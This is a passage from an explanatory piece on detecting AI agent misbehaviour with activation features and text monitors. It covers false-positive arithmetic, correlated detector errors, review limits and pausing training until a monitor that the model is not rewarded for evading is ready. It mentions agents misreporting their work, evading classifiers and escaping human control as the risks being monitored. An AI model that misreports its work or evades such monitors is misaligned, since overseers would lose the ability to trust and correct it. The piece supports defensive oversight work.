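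METR's review of the August report was not a replication as the checklist defines it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Testing a detector independently would require access to the model's activations, or at least a way to submit new transcripts and receive scores.

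Outsiders also lack an agreed standard to test against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. A claim about a detector's false positive rate on a stated population would be unusually easy to check.

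### The cost of waiting

Strict standards can also do harm by delaying a useful detector. In the example, the feature and the text monitor together catch about 47 misreports in every million transcripts. If the agent produces a million transcripts a week, waiting 12 weeks for a second team's results would let through more than 500 misreports that reviewers could have seen. Requiring the same evidence for every use would often leave a team with no monitor.

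Even a poor detector can help reviewers decide what to read. Suppose they can read 50 transcripts a week and one in 10,000 contains misbehaviour. If they choose transcripts at random, they will find a case about once every four years. If they choose from those flagged by a detector that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other transcripts, they will find one about every two weeks, even though fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts contain misbehaviour.

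Weak detectors can also work in combination. If two detectors each catch 90% of cases with 1% false positives, and their errors are independent, requiring both to raise an alarm catches 81% of cases with 0.01% false positives. About 45% of joint alarms would then be real. But if the other detector shares a tenth of the first one's false alarms, the joint false positive rate is 0.1% and only about 7% of joint alarms are real. Two features from the same library, chosen on the same transcripts, are likely to share many false alarms. A feature and a text monitor probably share fewer, but the team has to measure the overlap.

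These arguments justify using a weak detector to find misbehaviour, but not using it as a reason to relax other precautions. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms may stop reading carefully, and managers may take a month without alarms as evidence that the model is safe. A team can limit the risk of false reassurance by including the detection rate in any report that there were no alarms.

When the danger is serious, a company can delay the activity that needs monitoring instead of delaying the monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for pre-release models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. The classifier was designed so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most of the training then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused to await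 either manual review or a better version of the classifier.
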